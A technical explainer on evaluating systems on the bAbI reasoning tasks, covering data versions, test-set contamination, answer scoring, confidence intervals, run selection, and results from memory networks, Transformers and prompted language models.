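A model trained on a single task has fewer answers to choose from. Schlag and Schmidhuber's network gives each word in the current task's vocabulary a probability and answers with the most likely word. A jointly trained network has to choose from the words of all twenty tasks, so it must also learn what kind of answer each question calls for. But it sees twenty times as many questions, and training on one task can help with another. The extended memory network of 2015, for example, gained seven points on Task 17 from joint training.

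When papers compare separate and joint training, the models usually differ in other ways too. Schlag and Schmidhuber, for example, used a larger network for joint training. They also searched for good optimizer settings for the separate models but kept the defaults for the joint one. They used the same settings for all twenty separate models, in keeping with the request by Weston and colleagues not to tune per task.

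The choice between strong and weak supervision depends partly on the files, because strong supervision requires the supporting facts to be marked. The original files mark them, but some repackaged copies keep only the story, question and answer. Schlag and Schmidhuber ignored the marks because knowing which sentences matter makes the problem easier. Most comparisons after 2015 are between models trained on answers only, so a strongly supervised model's score should not be listed with theirs.

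Worked examples in a prompt for a pretrained language model should come from the training files and stay the same for every test question unless the report explains how they vary. Checking them by hand is worthwhile, since a model may imitate a mistake.

The researcher also has to decide how many of the data's conventions to explain in the prompt. A trained model learns from hundreds of examples that "above" means directly above in Task 17, or that Task 7 expects "none" for zero. A prompted model has this information only if the prompt includes it. Leaving the conventions out tests whether the model can guess them, which is a poor use of a reasoning test. Including intermediate steps in the worked examples can also affect the score, as GPT-3's results on Task 15 showed.

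### Fixed files or new ones

Results on the fixed files can be compared with more than ten years of published results. There is little reason to use anything else for a model that learns only from the bAbI training set.

Pretrained language models, however, may have trained on the test files, which have been on the public internet with their answers since 2015. More copies have since appeared, including *babi* (Muennighoff, 2023), which stores the data as plain question-and-answer records, and each such copy contains the correct answers. Tamari and colleagues also criticize bAbI as a static benchmark that has become saturated and has biases that models can exploit.

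The published generator, *bAbI tasks*, makes new stories with a single command. For example, `babi-tasks 19 1000` produces 1,000 examples of Task 19. The generator is a rewrite of the original program, so new files are similar to the official ones but may not be equally difficult. Since one story can contain several questions, counting the question lines in the output is safer than relying on the number in the command. Other researchers can repeat the test only if the new files are published with the results.

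New files protect against memorized answers. They do not make the sentences unfamiliar, because the people, rooms and verbs stay the same.

Testing a language model on both the fixed files and newly generated ones is the most informative choice. If it does clearly better on the fixed files than on new ones with the same settings, memorization is a likely explanation, though a difference between the two generators could also explain the gap. With 1,000 independent questions in each set and accuracy near 95%, a gap of less than about two points could be chance.

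### Wrong, ambiguous and repeated questions

Weston and colleagues describe the tasks as noiseless, and the official answers do contain very few errors. The known cases are in two tasks.

| Task | Problem | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The answer follows an old transfer of an object and ignores the latest one | Training story 8, lines 14 and 17; test story 63, line 27; test story 186, line 22 |
| 16 | Animals of the same kind have different colors, so the story supports more than one answer | About 6 training and 5 test questions, judging by the errors of Lee and colleagues' program |

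Lee and colleagues found the errors in Task 5 using the release available in 2015, so anyone excluding these questions should first check that the story numbers still match. The two questions on which Yang and colleagues' solver disagreed with the answer key were also ambiguous.

The errors are too rare to change whether a system passes. Two wrong answers in 1,000 lower the score on Task 5 by 0.2 points and the average over twenty tasks by 0.01. The simplest policy is to keep the official answers and mention any correction separately, so that results remain comparable.

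Because the answer key is wrong on two questions, a system that follows the latest transfer, as the rest of Task 5 requires, can score at most 99.8%. A system with a perfect score must have given the wrong answer to exactly those two questions. This could happen by luck, since there are only a few names to choose from, but with a pretrained model it is a reason to suspect that the test answers were in its training data.

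Overlap between the training and test sets is a separate problem, and the size of the world gives a rough idea of how much to expect. Two complete Task 1 stories will practically never coincide, because ten statements with 120 possibilities each can combine in about 6 × 10²⁰ ways. Task 4 is much smaller. Each of its stories has two statements and one question. Suppose that the two statements always place three of the six rooms in a line, as in the examples that Lee and colleagues reprint. Then the number of possible items is at most:

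- 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 orders for the three rooms;
- × 2, for a north–south or an east–west line;
- × 4, because each of the two statements has two wordings ("the office is north of the kitchen" or "the kitchen is south of the office");
- × 2, for the order of the statements;
- × 12, for the questions (three rooms, two directions and two ways of asking).

The product is 23,040. If the generator picks evenly among *N* possible items, the chance that a given test item also occurs among *n* training items is about

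1 − e^(−n/N).

This gives about 4% for 1,000 training questions and 35% for 10,000. The true share is probably higher, because some of the twelve questions have no answer in a given story, which reduces the number of possible items. On this estimate, a program that only looked up test items in the 10k training file would get at least a third of Task 4 right. A few lines of code comparing the training and test files would give the exact figure.

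### Deciding whether an answer is correct

Answers to the bAbI tasks get no partial credit, so a list with one object missing counts as an error. A model that picks from a fixed vocabulary is scored by exact match, so its output must be identical to the official answer.

List answers need more care. The files write them without spaces, as in "milk,apple" or "n,w". Schlag and Schmidhuber describe every answer as a single word, so their network presumably treats a whole list as one vocabulary entry. This makes the list tasks easier than they look. With the usual three objects, Task 8 has only 16 possible answers, made up of one empty answer ("nothing"), three single objects, six ordered pairs and six ordered triples. A model that has to produce the names one at a time and decide when to stop has a harder problem.

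In Task 19 the answer is a list of directions, and their order matters. In one of the 2015 paper's examples, the office is south of the bedroom and the bathroom is west of the bedroom. The way from the office to the bathroom is north, then west. The reverse order is wrong because the story has no room west of the office.

Task 8 asks what a person is holding, so the order of the objects in the answer doesn't matter, but the official answers list them in the order the person acquired them. A trained model can learn this rule, so exact match is fair to it. For a prompted model that has not been told the rule, it is better to compare the two lists as sets, ignoring order. Since this is more lenient, a report that compares a language model with older systems should give both scores.

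Free-form output from a language model has to be reduced to one of the official answers before any comparison. If the model writes "Mary is in the office.", exact match against "office" fails. A common remedy is to search the output for the official answer, but this produces false positives:

- "None" contains the letters of "one", so a naive search accepts it in Task 7 when the correct answer is "one".
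- "I do not know" contains "no" twice, which is the correct answer to about half of the questions in Task 6.
- "Mary left the garden and went to the office" contains both rooms, so it counts as correct whichever of the two is the answer.

A more reliable procedure has four steps.

1. The prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed form, for example on a last line beginning with "Answer:".
2. The script takes only the text after that marker, puts it in lower case and removes punctuation and articles.
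3. It converts variants to the official wording, such as "2" to "two" in Task 7 and "north" to "n" in Task 19. At least one repackaged copy of the data already spells out the directions, so the official answer may need the same conversion.
4. It compares whole words, as an ordered list in Task 19 and, for a prompted model, as a set in Task 8.

An output with no readable answer after the marker counts as wrong, and the report should give the number of such outputs. A large number on an easy task suggests a fault in the prompt or the script.

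Instead of having the model answer in free text, the researcher can give it a closed list of candidates, such as the six rooms, and take the one to which it assigns the highest probability. No answer can then be marked wrong because of its form. The model also can't give an answer of the wrong kind, so its score may be higher than with free text.

### Accuracy, mean error and failed tasks

Three measures summarize the results. If a system answers *c* of the *n* test questions in a task correctly,

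accuracy = c / n and error = 1 − c / n.

The mean error is the average of the errors on the twenty tasks. The number of failed tasks is the number with an error above 5%, so a system that scores exactly 95% on a task passes it.

The mean error gives each task the same weight. Some evaluation software instead pools all the questions and computes one accuracy, which gives more weight to tasks with more questions. The two methods are equivalent when each task has 1,000 questions, but they can give different results when the software samples stories at random, because a Task 20 story has about eleven questions and a Task 4 story has only one.

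The 95% threshold is arbitrary, and a small difference in accuracy can turn a pass into a fail. When joint training caused the extended memory network to fail three more tasks, the two-point drop on Task 18 counted as much as the 20-point drop on Task 4. Chance alone could just about produce a two-point change on 1,000 questions.

### How precise a score on 1,000 questions is

The test questions are a sample of all those the generator could have produced. With another sample, the same system would get a slightly different score. For an accuracy *a* on *n* independent questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

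√(a(1 − a) / n).

The standard error of a 95% score on 1,000 questions is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 93.6% to 96.4%.

A system that scores 95% on 1,000 questions may have a true accuracy above or below the 95% pass mark. A system whose true accuracy is 94% has about a one in ten chance of passing, and one at 96% has about a one in twenty chance of failing. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its true accuracy is above 95%, a system needs at least 962 correct answers.

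The formula fails for a perfect score, because it gives an interval of zero width. With no errors in *n* questions, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 questions.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which holds best for Tasks 4, 16 and 19, where every question has its own story. In the other tasks, a model that misreads one statement may get several questions in the same story wrong. Let *m* be the number of questions per story and ρ the correlation between results within a story. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if a model always gets all or none of a story's questions right. The interval then becomes wider by a factor of

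√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The next table gives the interval around a score of 95% for two values of ρ. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, and 1 is the worst case.

| Task | Stories | Questions per story | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 16 and 19 | 1,000 | 1 | 93.6–96.4 | 93.6–96.4 |
| 15 | 250 | 4 | 93.3–96.7 | 92.3–97.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 93.2–96.8 | 92.0–98.0 |
| 17 | 125 | 8 | 92.9–97.1 | 91.2–98.8 |
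| 20 | 93 | 10.8 | 92.7–97.3 | 90.6–99.4 |

The researcher can use the bootstrap to find the interval without estimating ρ. This means drawing stories at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and computing the accuracy on all their questions. After this is repeated a thousand times, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole stories accounts for the dependence between questions from the same story.

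Two systems that answer the same test questions allow a sharper comparison than their separate intervals. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. Let *b* be the number that only the first system gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

|b − c| / √(b + c)

is greater than 1.96. Suppose one system scores 96% and another 95% on 1,000 questions, a difference of ten answers. If *b* = 12 and *c* = 2, the value is 2.7 and the difference is unlikely to be chance. If *b* = 40 and *c* = 30, it is 1.2 and chance is a sufficient explanation. (Questions that share a story weaken this test too.) The comparison needs a record of every answer, which few papers publish. An exception is the set of answers from Kuratov and colleagues' benchmark, which hides bAbI stories in long texts. A public catalogue at Stanford records each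 answer as right or wrong for 83 test subjects, the models under evaluation.

### Best run or average run

Training a neural network involves chance, because it begins from random numbers. Two runs with identical data and settings can end with very different scores. Schlag and Schmidhuber give enough detail to show how much the choice of run matters. They trained their network on all twenty tasks jointly and list the error of eight runs on every task. Their overall error can be summarized in four ways:

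| What to report | Mean error | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on each task, whichever run it came from | 0.46% | 0 |
| Best single run | 0.78% | 0 |
| Average of the eight runs | 1.34% | 0.88 |
| Worst single run | 2.40% | 3 |

No single network produced the figure in the first row, because it takes the result for Task 17 from one run and the result for Task 19 from another. Schlag and Schmidhuber do not report it as their result, but readers may be tempted to compute it from the column of "best" values in their detailed table. The error of the best single run does come from one network, but it is still too optimistic as a forecast of what someone else will get by training the network once. That result is likely to be closer to the average.

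The paper reports the average as 1.34 ± 0.52. Its caption calls the second number a variance, but the eight runs show that it is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average. A caption also gives the number of runs as ten, but the eight listed produce exactly these figures. Such slips are common, and readers can spot these only because the paper lists every run.

An average can mislead as well. When they trained a separate network for each task, with five runs per task, the best run on Task 19 had an error of 0.0%, while the average was 12.64% with a standard deviation of 17.39. According to Schlag and Schmidhuber, a run on this task either reaches perfect accuracy or gets stuck. They report 0.4 failed tasks per run, which fits two failures in five runs. The two failed runs must then have had an error of about

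5 × 12.64 / 2 = 31.6%.

Three runs in five solved the task and two got about a third of the questions wrong, so no run had an error near the 12.64% average. This task alone contributes 0.63 points of the suite's 1.12% average error, whereas the suite's best-run error is 0.17%.

Reporting only the best run also favors groups with more computing power. If each run has a 60% chance of solving Task 19, a single run fails 40% of the time, but all five of five runs fail only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Best-run results from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used about the same number of runs. Schlag and Schmidhuber included best results because earlier papers had published nothing else, and they note that it is unclear how much unstable runs affected those papers' results.

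Researchers can legitimately pick the best of several runs by keeping the one with the lowest validation error and measuring it once on the test set. Anyone who repeats this with the same number of runs can expect a similar result. Choosing the run by test error makes the reported error too low on average, because the test answers influenced the choice.

The rule for discarding failed runs also needs to be fixed in advance. Schlag and Schmidhuber restart training if the network's numbers become invalid during the first 50 steps. This rule is harmless because 50 steps is far too early to tell how well a run will do.

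Prompting a language model involves no training run, but similar choices arise. Repeated runs differ if the model picks its words partly at random, and trying ten prompts and reporting the best is the same as reporting the best of ten runs. The remedy is also the same, which is to choose the prompt on training or validation questions and then run the test questions once.

### What a report must state

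A reader can interpret a bAbI score only if the report gives the following information.

- **Data:** the version, language and size, with the number of training and validation questions, for example "version 1.2, English, 9,000 training and 1,000 validation questions per task". A repackaged copy needs its source and download date. The copy by Muennighoff, for instance, lacked Task 20 from February 2023 until an October commit, apparently in 2024.
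- **Tasks:** their official numbers, and the number of test stories and questions for each if the test set is not complete.
- **Training:** one model per task or one for all, answers only or supporting facts too, any pretraining, and whether the settings were the same for every task.
- **Prompt:** the full text, the source of the worked examples, and whether the model could write out its steps.
- **New stories:** the generator's settings and the files themselves.
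- **Scoring:** the rule for extracting an answer, the treatment of order in Task 8, the number of unreadable outputs and any corrected labels.
- **Results:** the accuracy on each task, with the mean error and the number of failed tasks as a summary.
- **Runs:** how many there were, how the reported one was chosen, and the mean and standard deviation, or each run's result if some runs solved a task and others did not.
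- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval for any score near the 95% threshold, and whether it allows for questions that share a story.

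## What scores systems have reached

In the 2015 experiment, the best network failed four tasks even though its training data marked the supporting facts. By 2020, a network trained on answers alone made about one error in 250 questions across the suite. Most of that progress came on the 10k version. Weston and colleagues had posed the problem with 1,000 training questions per task, and with that much data the best network described below still failed three tasks.

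### Learning where to look from the answers

The original memory network picks the highest-scoring statement at each hop. A small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the pick unchanged, so an error in the answer doesn't show which way to adjust them. Training therefore needed the marked supporting facts. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced the pick with a weighted average over all the statements.

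Each statement *i* has two learned vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content, and the question is a vector u. One hop has three steps:

1. Each statement gets a weight pᵢ = exp(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · mⱼ). The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This formula is called a softmax.
2. The network adds up the content vectors in proportion to their weights: o = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ.
3. It adds the result to the question, and u + o serves as the question for the next hop.

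After the last hop, the network turns the final vector into a probability for each possible answer. Because every statement contributes a little to the answer, training can trace an error back to the weights and shift them towards more useful statements.

A network can learn to put its weight on the right statements without having them marked in training. In one Task 2 story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The trained network gave the statement that John took the milk a weight of 0.88 in the first hop and 1.00 in the second. In the third, it put all its weight on the statement that he moved to the hallway.

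The number of hops matters a great deal. With joint training on the 1k version, going from one hop to two cut the error on Task 2 from 62.0% to 15.6%, and the mean error over all tasks from 25.8% to 15.6%. A third hop brought the mean down to 13.3%. Other changes helped with particular tasks:

- **Position encoding.** The network scales each word's vector according to its place in the sentence, so two sentences with the same words in a different order look different. The error on Task 4 fell from 32.0% to 3.8%.
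- **Linear start.** Training begins without the softmax inside the hops, which makes good settings easier to find, and restores it later. The error on Task 16 fell from 52.1% to 1.6%.
- **Nonlinearity between hops.** Sukhbaatar and colleagues took this idea from Neural Reasoner and combined it with a larger network, trained on the 10k version. The error fell from 66.5% to 2.3% on Task 19, and from 40.7% to 18.6% on Task 17.

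The larger network got 51.8% of the Task 16 questions wrong, although smaller versions had solved that task, so no version passed the whole suite. The larger network probably failed because it reuses the same vectors at every hop. Two jointly trained networks with that design also got about half of the Task 16 questions wrong.

On the 1k version, the best jointly trained network had a mean error of 12.4%, against 6.7% for the strongly supervised network of 2015. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained the older design without marks showing which statements were relevant, and used shared words to guess instead. Its error was 40.2%, so the gain came from the weighted average and the training it makes possible. More data alone was not enough, since the LSTM still failed sixteen tasks with 10,000 training questions for each.

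### Updating a memory while reading

An end-to-end memory network stores the statements separately and does all its reasoning after it receives the question. Two networks from 2016 update their memory as they process the story.

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer (DNC). Its memory is a grid of numbers separate from the neural network that uses it, called the controller, much as a computer's memory is separate from its processor. After each word, the controller can write to rows of the grid and read rows back, either by their similarity to a pattern it produces or in the order in which it wrote them. It learns when to do each of these things from the correct answers given in training.

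The DNC was not designed specifically for stories, and Wayne and Graves (2016) report in *Differentiable neural computers* that it also learned to answer questions about family trees and a map of the London Underground. This generality makes bAbI harder for the DNC, because it has to work out which words belong to the same sentence. The other networks in this comparison, apart from the LSTM, receive each sentence as a unit. For this reason, Schlag and Schmidhuber consider their own comparison with the DNC somewhat inconclusive.

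The DNC's results also varied widely between runs, with a mean error of 3.8% in the best run and 12.8% on average. Later papers give different figures for the average number of tasks it failed. Schlag and Schmidhuber list 8.2, while *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) lists 11.2. The two figures probably come from different versions of the DNC, so anyone who cites one should name the source.

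The recurrent entity network, from *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, has a set of memory slots that can each follow one person or object. A slot has a fixed key *w* and a changing content *h*. For each statement *s*, the slot computes a gate,

g = σ(s · h + s · w),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The closer the gate is to 1, the more the statement changes the slot's content.

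Suppose one slot represents the football. The statement "Mary got the football" matches the slot's key, so the gate opens and the slot's content now includes Mary. The next statement, "Mary went to the garden", does not mention the football, but it matches the Mary in the content, so the gate opens again and the slot adds the garden. When someone asks where the football is, the network needs only one lookup because it linked the two facts while reading.

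The recurrent entity network was the first to pass all twenty tasks, with a mean error of 0.5% when trained on 10,000 questions per task. That result comes from training a separate network on each task and taking the best runs. For one network trained on all the tasks together, Schlag and Schmidhuber list an average error of 9.7% and five failed tasks. Accuracy also dropped considerably with 1,000 training questions per task, and "Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks" stresses that this version remained an open problem.

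### Repeating one step

The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the input gathers information from the others through attention, a weighting like the one in the memory network. The Transformer does badly when trained from scratch on bAbI. *Universal Transformers* reports a mean error of 22.1% and twelve failed tasks after joint training on the 10k version. Changing the network's size and settings did not help, because it always overfitted, learning the training questions but not how to answer new ones.

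The Universal Transformer replaces the standard Transformer's stack of layers with one layer that it applies repeatedly. This cut the mean error under joint training from 22.1% to 0.47%. A plausible reason is that following a chain of facts takes the same kind of lookup several times, and a network that reuses its layer has to learn the lookup only once, while a standard Transformer has to learn it separately in each layer.

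A further version uses dynamic halting, in which each position stops once the network predicts that it needs no more processing. This reduced the error to 0.29%. The average number of steps per position rose with the number of supporting facts, from 2.3 with one to 3.1 with two and 3.8 with three. In the three-fact tasks, many positions stopped after one or two steps and only a few continued, which suggests that the network learned to ignore most distractors. On the 1k version of the tasks, the network with dynamic halting failed three tasks with separate training and five with joint training.

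### Storing relations as well as items

Lee and colleagues had solved nearly the whole suite with matrices whose contents they chose by hand. Schlag and Schmidhuber built a recurrent network that learns such representations from the answers. Its memory is a three-dimensional array of numbers, F. The network breaks the sentence "Mary went to the kitchen" into an entity, a relation and a second entity, roughly Mary, *is at* and kitchen, and adds the outer product of their vectors to F. Later, multiplying F by the vectors for Mary and *is at* returns the vector for the kitchen.

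If the next statement is that Mary went to the garden, the network makes three changes to F:

- The *write* operation looks up Mary's old location, subtracts that fact and adds the new one.
- The *move* operation stores the old location, the kitchen, under a second relation, which could mean *was at before*.
- The *backlink* operation stores the new fact in reverse, so that the garden leads to Mary.

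The network learns its own vectors for the relations, so their names are only descriptive labels. To answer a question, the network can make up to three lookups, each starting from the result of the previous one.

Schlag and Schmidhuber removed operations to see which tasks needed them. With *write* alone, the network failed Tasks 3, 6, 9, 10, 12, 13, 17 and 19. Adding *move* left Tasks 9, 10, 13 and 17 unsolved, and adding *backlink* instead left only Task 3. The failure on Task 3 without *move* fits the design, because the task asks where an object was earlier and *move* preserves old locations. Schlag and Schmidhuber were surprised that *write* alone solved so many tasks, some of which seem to need more steps.

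They also examined what the network had learned on Task 3. Its vectors for the first entity fell into four clear groups, one for each person. Its vectors for the first relation fell into three looser groups, for moving, picking something up and putting it down. These match the simulation's commands `go`, `get` and `drop`, which the network was never given.

*Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (2020) adds a second memory, so that an item memory holds what the network has read and a relational memory, again a three-dimensional array, holds links between the stored items. Standard attention reduces the match between two items to a single number, but this network keeps a vector for each match and combines it with a third item in an outer product. The relational memory can therefore record how two items are related as well as how strongly.

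The network's average error over ten runs was 0.39%, compared with 1.34% for Schlag and Schmidhuber's. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* attributes the difference to the item memory. The two networks also differ in other ways, and the experiments that vary the new network's parts use other tasks, so the explanation is unproven for bAbI.

Nine of the ten runs passed all twenty tasks. The tenth failed Task 19 with an error of 8.8%, and two other runs came close to failing it, with errors of 4.4% and 4.7%. Tasks 3, 17 and 19 account for about two thirds of the average error.

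### The trained networks compared

All the networks in the table trained on answers only. "Separate" means one network per task, and the number after a ± sign is the standard deviation between runs. The figures for the entity network and the averages for the DNC come from Schlag and Schmidhuber. The lowest error for their own network, 0.81%, comes from *Self-Attentive Associative Memory*. Schlag and Schmidhuber's detailed table gives 0.78% for the best run, but it lists only eight runs although they report ten.

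| Network | Version | Training | Mean error (%) | Failed tasks | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 1k | joint | 12.4 | 11 | best of 10 |
| End-to-end memory network | 10k | joint | 7.5 | 6 | best of 10 |
| End-to-end memory network, larger | 10k | separate | 4.2 | 3 | best of 10 |
| DNC | 10k | joint | 3.8 | 2 | best |
| DNC | 10k | joint | 12.8 ± 4.7 | 8.2 | mean |
| Entity network | 10k | separate | 0.5 | 0 | best |
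| Entity network | 10k | joint | 9.7 ± 2.6 | 5 | mean |
| Universal Transformer | 1k | joint | 7.78 | 5 | best of 10 |
| Universal Transformer | 1k | separate | 4.55 | 3 | best of 10 |
| Universal Transformer | 10k | joint | 0.29 | 0 | best of 10 |
| Universal Transformer | 10k | separate | 0.21 | 0 | best of 10 |
| Schlag and Schmidhuber's network | 10k | joint | 0.81 | 0 | best of 10 |
| Schlag and Schmidhuber's network | 10k | joint | 1.34 ± 0.52 | 0.9 | mean of 10 |
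| Self-attentive associative memory | 10k | joint | 0.15 | 0 | best of 10 |
| Self-attentive associative memory | 10k | joint | 0.39 ± 0.18 | 0.1 | mean of 10 |

Rows are comparable only if they have the same version, training and kind of run. For the best jointly trained run on the 10k version, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, 0.81%, 0.29% and 0.15%. For the average run, it fell from 12.8% to 9.7%, 1.34% and 0.39%. The rules for picking the best run also differ. Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the run with the lowest training error, while *Universal Transformers* used the validation set. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also used release 1.1 of the tasks, while the results for the last two networks are from release 1.2.

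Published comparisons sometimes mix these categories. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* compares jointly trained networks but gives 0.21% as the Universal Transformer's best error, which is the figure for separate training. The joint figure is 0.29%, which doesn't change the order of the two networks. Yang and colleagues list 99.85% as the average accuracy of self-attentive associative memory, but that is the accuracy of its best run. The scores for single tasks in the same column are averages over runs, and the matching overall average is 99.61%.

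### Prompted language models

The GPT-3 model that Yang and colleagues tested dates from 2022, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The GPT-3 model reached the 95% pass threshold on six tasks when it answered directly and on ten when the examples in the prompt also spelled out the relevant information. The additional passes were on Tasks 11, 15, 16 and 18. The longer prompt also raised accuracy on Task 14 from 78.0% to 91.5%, but it slightly lowered accuracy on Task 7.

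GPT-3 averaged 80.3% and 86.2% with the two prompts, well below the small networks trained on 10,000 questions per task. These results are not directly comparable, because GPT-3 saw only a few examples and had to infer the data's conventions from them. The median scores that Kuratov and colleagues published for plain stories in 2024 are also historical.

### Language models paired with a logic solver

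Yang and colleagues also had GPT-3 translate the stories into facts and left the reasoning to a logic solver. The prompt lists the available keywords, such as `pickup`, `drop` and `go`, and gives examples. GPT-3 turns "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into `go(Max, bathroom)`, usually translating one sentence at a time. The solver combines these facts with hand-written rules, including the rule that a state continues until something changes it.

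Dividing the work this way raised average accuracy to 99.99%, with 100% on Tasks 3 and 19, where GPT-3 alone had done worst. GPT-3 could therefore read the sentences of these tasks correctly but had trouble combining them. The result is weaker evidence about whether a language model can reason, because people wrote the rules and chose which set each task would use.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, from 2025, tries to remove the hand-written rules. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters whose weights are public, to translate the sentences, and a program called ILASP to learn the rules. The system works through the training questions as follows:

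1. A standard language tool, spaCy, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for.
2. Llama translates each statement and question into a logical fact, and also produces patterns that limit which rules ILASP may consider.
3. The solver tries to answer the question with the rules learned so far.
4. If the answer is wrong, the system passes the story, the correct answer and a wrong answer to ILASP, which searches for the shortest set of rules that gives the correct answer and excludes the wrong one.

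For instance, if Daniel goes to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, and the system answers that he is in the kitchen, ILASP must find rules that place him in the bedroom at the end and not in the kitchen. Under these rules, going to a room must both put him there and end his stay in the previous room. For tasks about events, the system starts with only the general principle that states persist.

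The system solved all the tasks except 2, 3 and 5, though the researchers helped it on Tasks 7 and 17. For Task 17 they ruled out rules that refer to themselves. This made learning feasible, but the remaining rules presumably cannot cover every chain of positions, and accuracy on the task was 97.8%.

The perfect scores on Tasks 11 and 13 should be read with caution, because those tasks test whether a system can link pronouns to people, and spaCy has already done that before Llama or ILASP processes the story. The study also gives no score for Llama 3.3 answering the questions by itself. It relies on the GPT results from 2023 to show that language models alone do worse, so it leaves open how much the learned rules add to a language model of 2025.

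### Continued training on synthetic stories

Researchers can also train a language model further on bAbI-style stories. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* did this in 2025 with SmolLM2, the small model that had scored 54.9% before the extra training. The paper used the bAbI tasks as a convenient skill to teach, mainly to study how much of its general ability the model would lose.

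Training on one narrow kind of text tends to make a model worse at other tasks. A common remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the new training data. In one study, researchers tried total amounts from 10 million to 1 billion tokens, with 5% to 25% replay. Scores on the bAbI tasks stopped improving at about 316 million tokens, and 5% to 10% replay was enough to protect the average score on eight general benchmarks.

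Arithmetic word problems were an exception. One problem asks how many of 40 screws are left after assembling four tables, each with four legs that need two screws apiece. The original model correctly answered 8. After the bAbI training, a model left out the second screw in each leg and answered 24, even though 40% of its training text was replay. With general text alone, replay had to make up more than 80% of the training text to keep performance on such problems. Much lower proportions were enough when 15% of the replay was mathematical text.

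This study's bAbI scores do not belong in the table of trained networks, because its test uses unfamiliar names and worked examples, and its training leaves out Task 20.

### What saturation does to the suite

By 2020 the 10k version was saturated, meaning that most competitive systems scored close to the maximum. *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* lists best-run errors of 0.15%, 0.18% and 0.21% for three very different designs, so the scores no longer show which design is the best idea.

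The test sets contain 20,000 questions in total, so an error of 0.15% means 30 wrong answers, and the Universal Transformer's 0.29% means 58. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs of a single network, since self-attentive associative memory made between 30 and 146 errors in each of its ten runs. Ten of the 30 errors in its best run are on Tasks 5 and 16, the two tasks known to contain mislabeled or ambiguous questions. As a system approaches a perfect score, a larger share of its remaining errors may come from the data.

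Saturation also makes a benchmark less useful as a guide for research. Tamari and colleagues found that networks built for bAbI and pretrained models both score above 99% on the original tasks they used. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles, pretraining brings large and consistent gains. A researcher who had relied on bAbI alone would have had little reason to try pretraining. Concurrence, the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same models in the same order, is also very low between bAbI and SQuAD. When models all score between 99% and 100%, their order is mostly accidental and unlikely to match any other ranking.

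Papers still report progress on the suite. The 2023 study of a DNC variant reports an average error of 2.5%, with one failed task per run, and treats an earlier variant's 3.2% as the state of the art. Self-attentive associative memory had already reached an average error of 0.39% in 2020. The gap may be partly due to the DNC variant reading words instead of whole sentences, but the 2023 comparison alone makes the suite look harder than it is.

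No developer of frontier models appears to have published scores on the twenty plain tasks for its 2025 or 2026 models. Recent work uses the tasks mainly for small or experimental models. *Voltic*, for example, allows its recurrent networks only 32 tokens for an answer, which leaves little room to write out intermediate steps.

Current frontier models would very probably pass most of the tasks, given a clear prompt and room to reason. This would be weak evidence of their ability, since a small network trained on the data could do the same in 2018. A failure would be more informative because the tasks are so simple, provided the prompt and scoring were sound. The suite is now more useful for detecting faults than for ranking strong models.

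The 1k version is still useful for comparing architectures that learn from scratch. The jointly trained Universal Transformer had an error of 0.29% with 10,000 questions per task and 7.78% with 1,000. Yang and colleagues reprint a similar drop for the Query-Reduction Network, whose average accuracy fell from 99.7% to 90.1%, with seven tasks below the pass threshold. A new architecture trained only on answers therefore has more room to show an improvement on the 1k version than on the 10k version.

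## Checking whether a system uses the story

A network can score well on a task without combining the story and the question if either one alone narrows down the answer. Researchers test for this by training the same network on mismatched data. A question-only baseline receives the question with an unrelated story, and a passage-only baseline receives the story with an unrelated question. If either baseline does almost as well as a network trained on intact data, a high score on that task is poor evidence that a system combined the story and the question.

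Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran both baselines on all twenty bAbI tasks and on four other reading tests. They argue that everyone who publishes such a dataset should run these baselines on it.

### The experiment of 2018

The bAbI experiments used a key-value memory network with three hops. This design stores each item as a key, which it compares with the question, and a value, which it reads out. Here the key and value held the same story text, so the network worked much like the end-to-end memory network.

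The same architecture was trained on three forms of each task. The first was the intact data. In the passage-only form, the questions were reassigned at random but each story kept its correct answer. In the question-only form, the story was randomized.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column comes from RStudio's tutorial *Trains a two-branch recurrent network on the bAbI dataset*, whose network reads the intact story and the question word by word in separate branches.

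| Task | Intact | Question only | Passage only | Recurrent network, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 18 | 53 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 17 | 86 | 50 |
| 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 22 | 59 | 62.9 |
| 5 | 99 | 34 | 31 | 61.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 48 | 50.7 |
| 7 | 94 | 48 | 85 | 78.9 |
| 8 | 97 | 34 | 79 | 77.2 |
| 9 | 99 | 64 | 63 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 98 | 44 | 47 | 47.7 |
| 11 | 94 | 17 | 71 | 74.9 |
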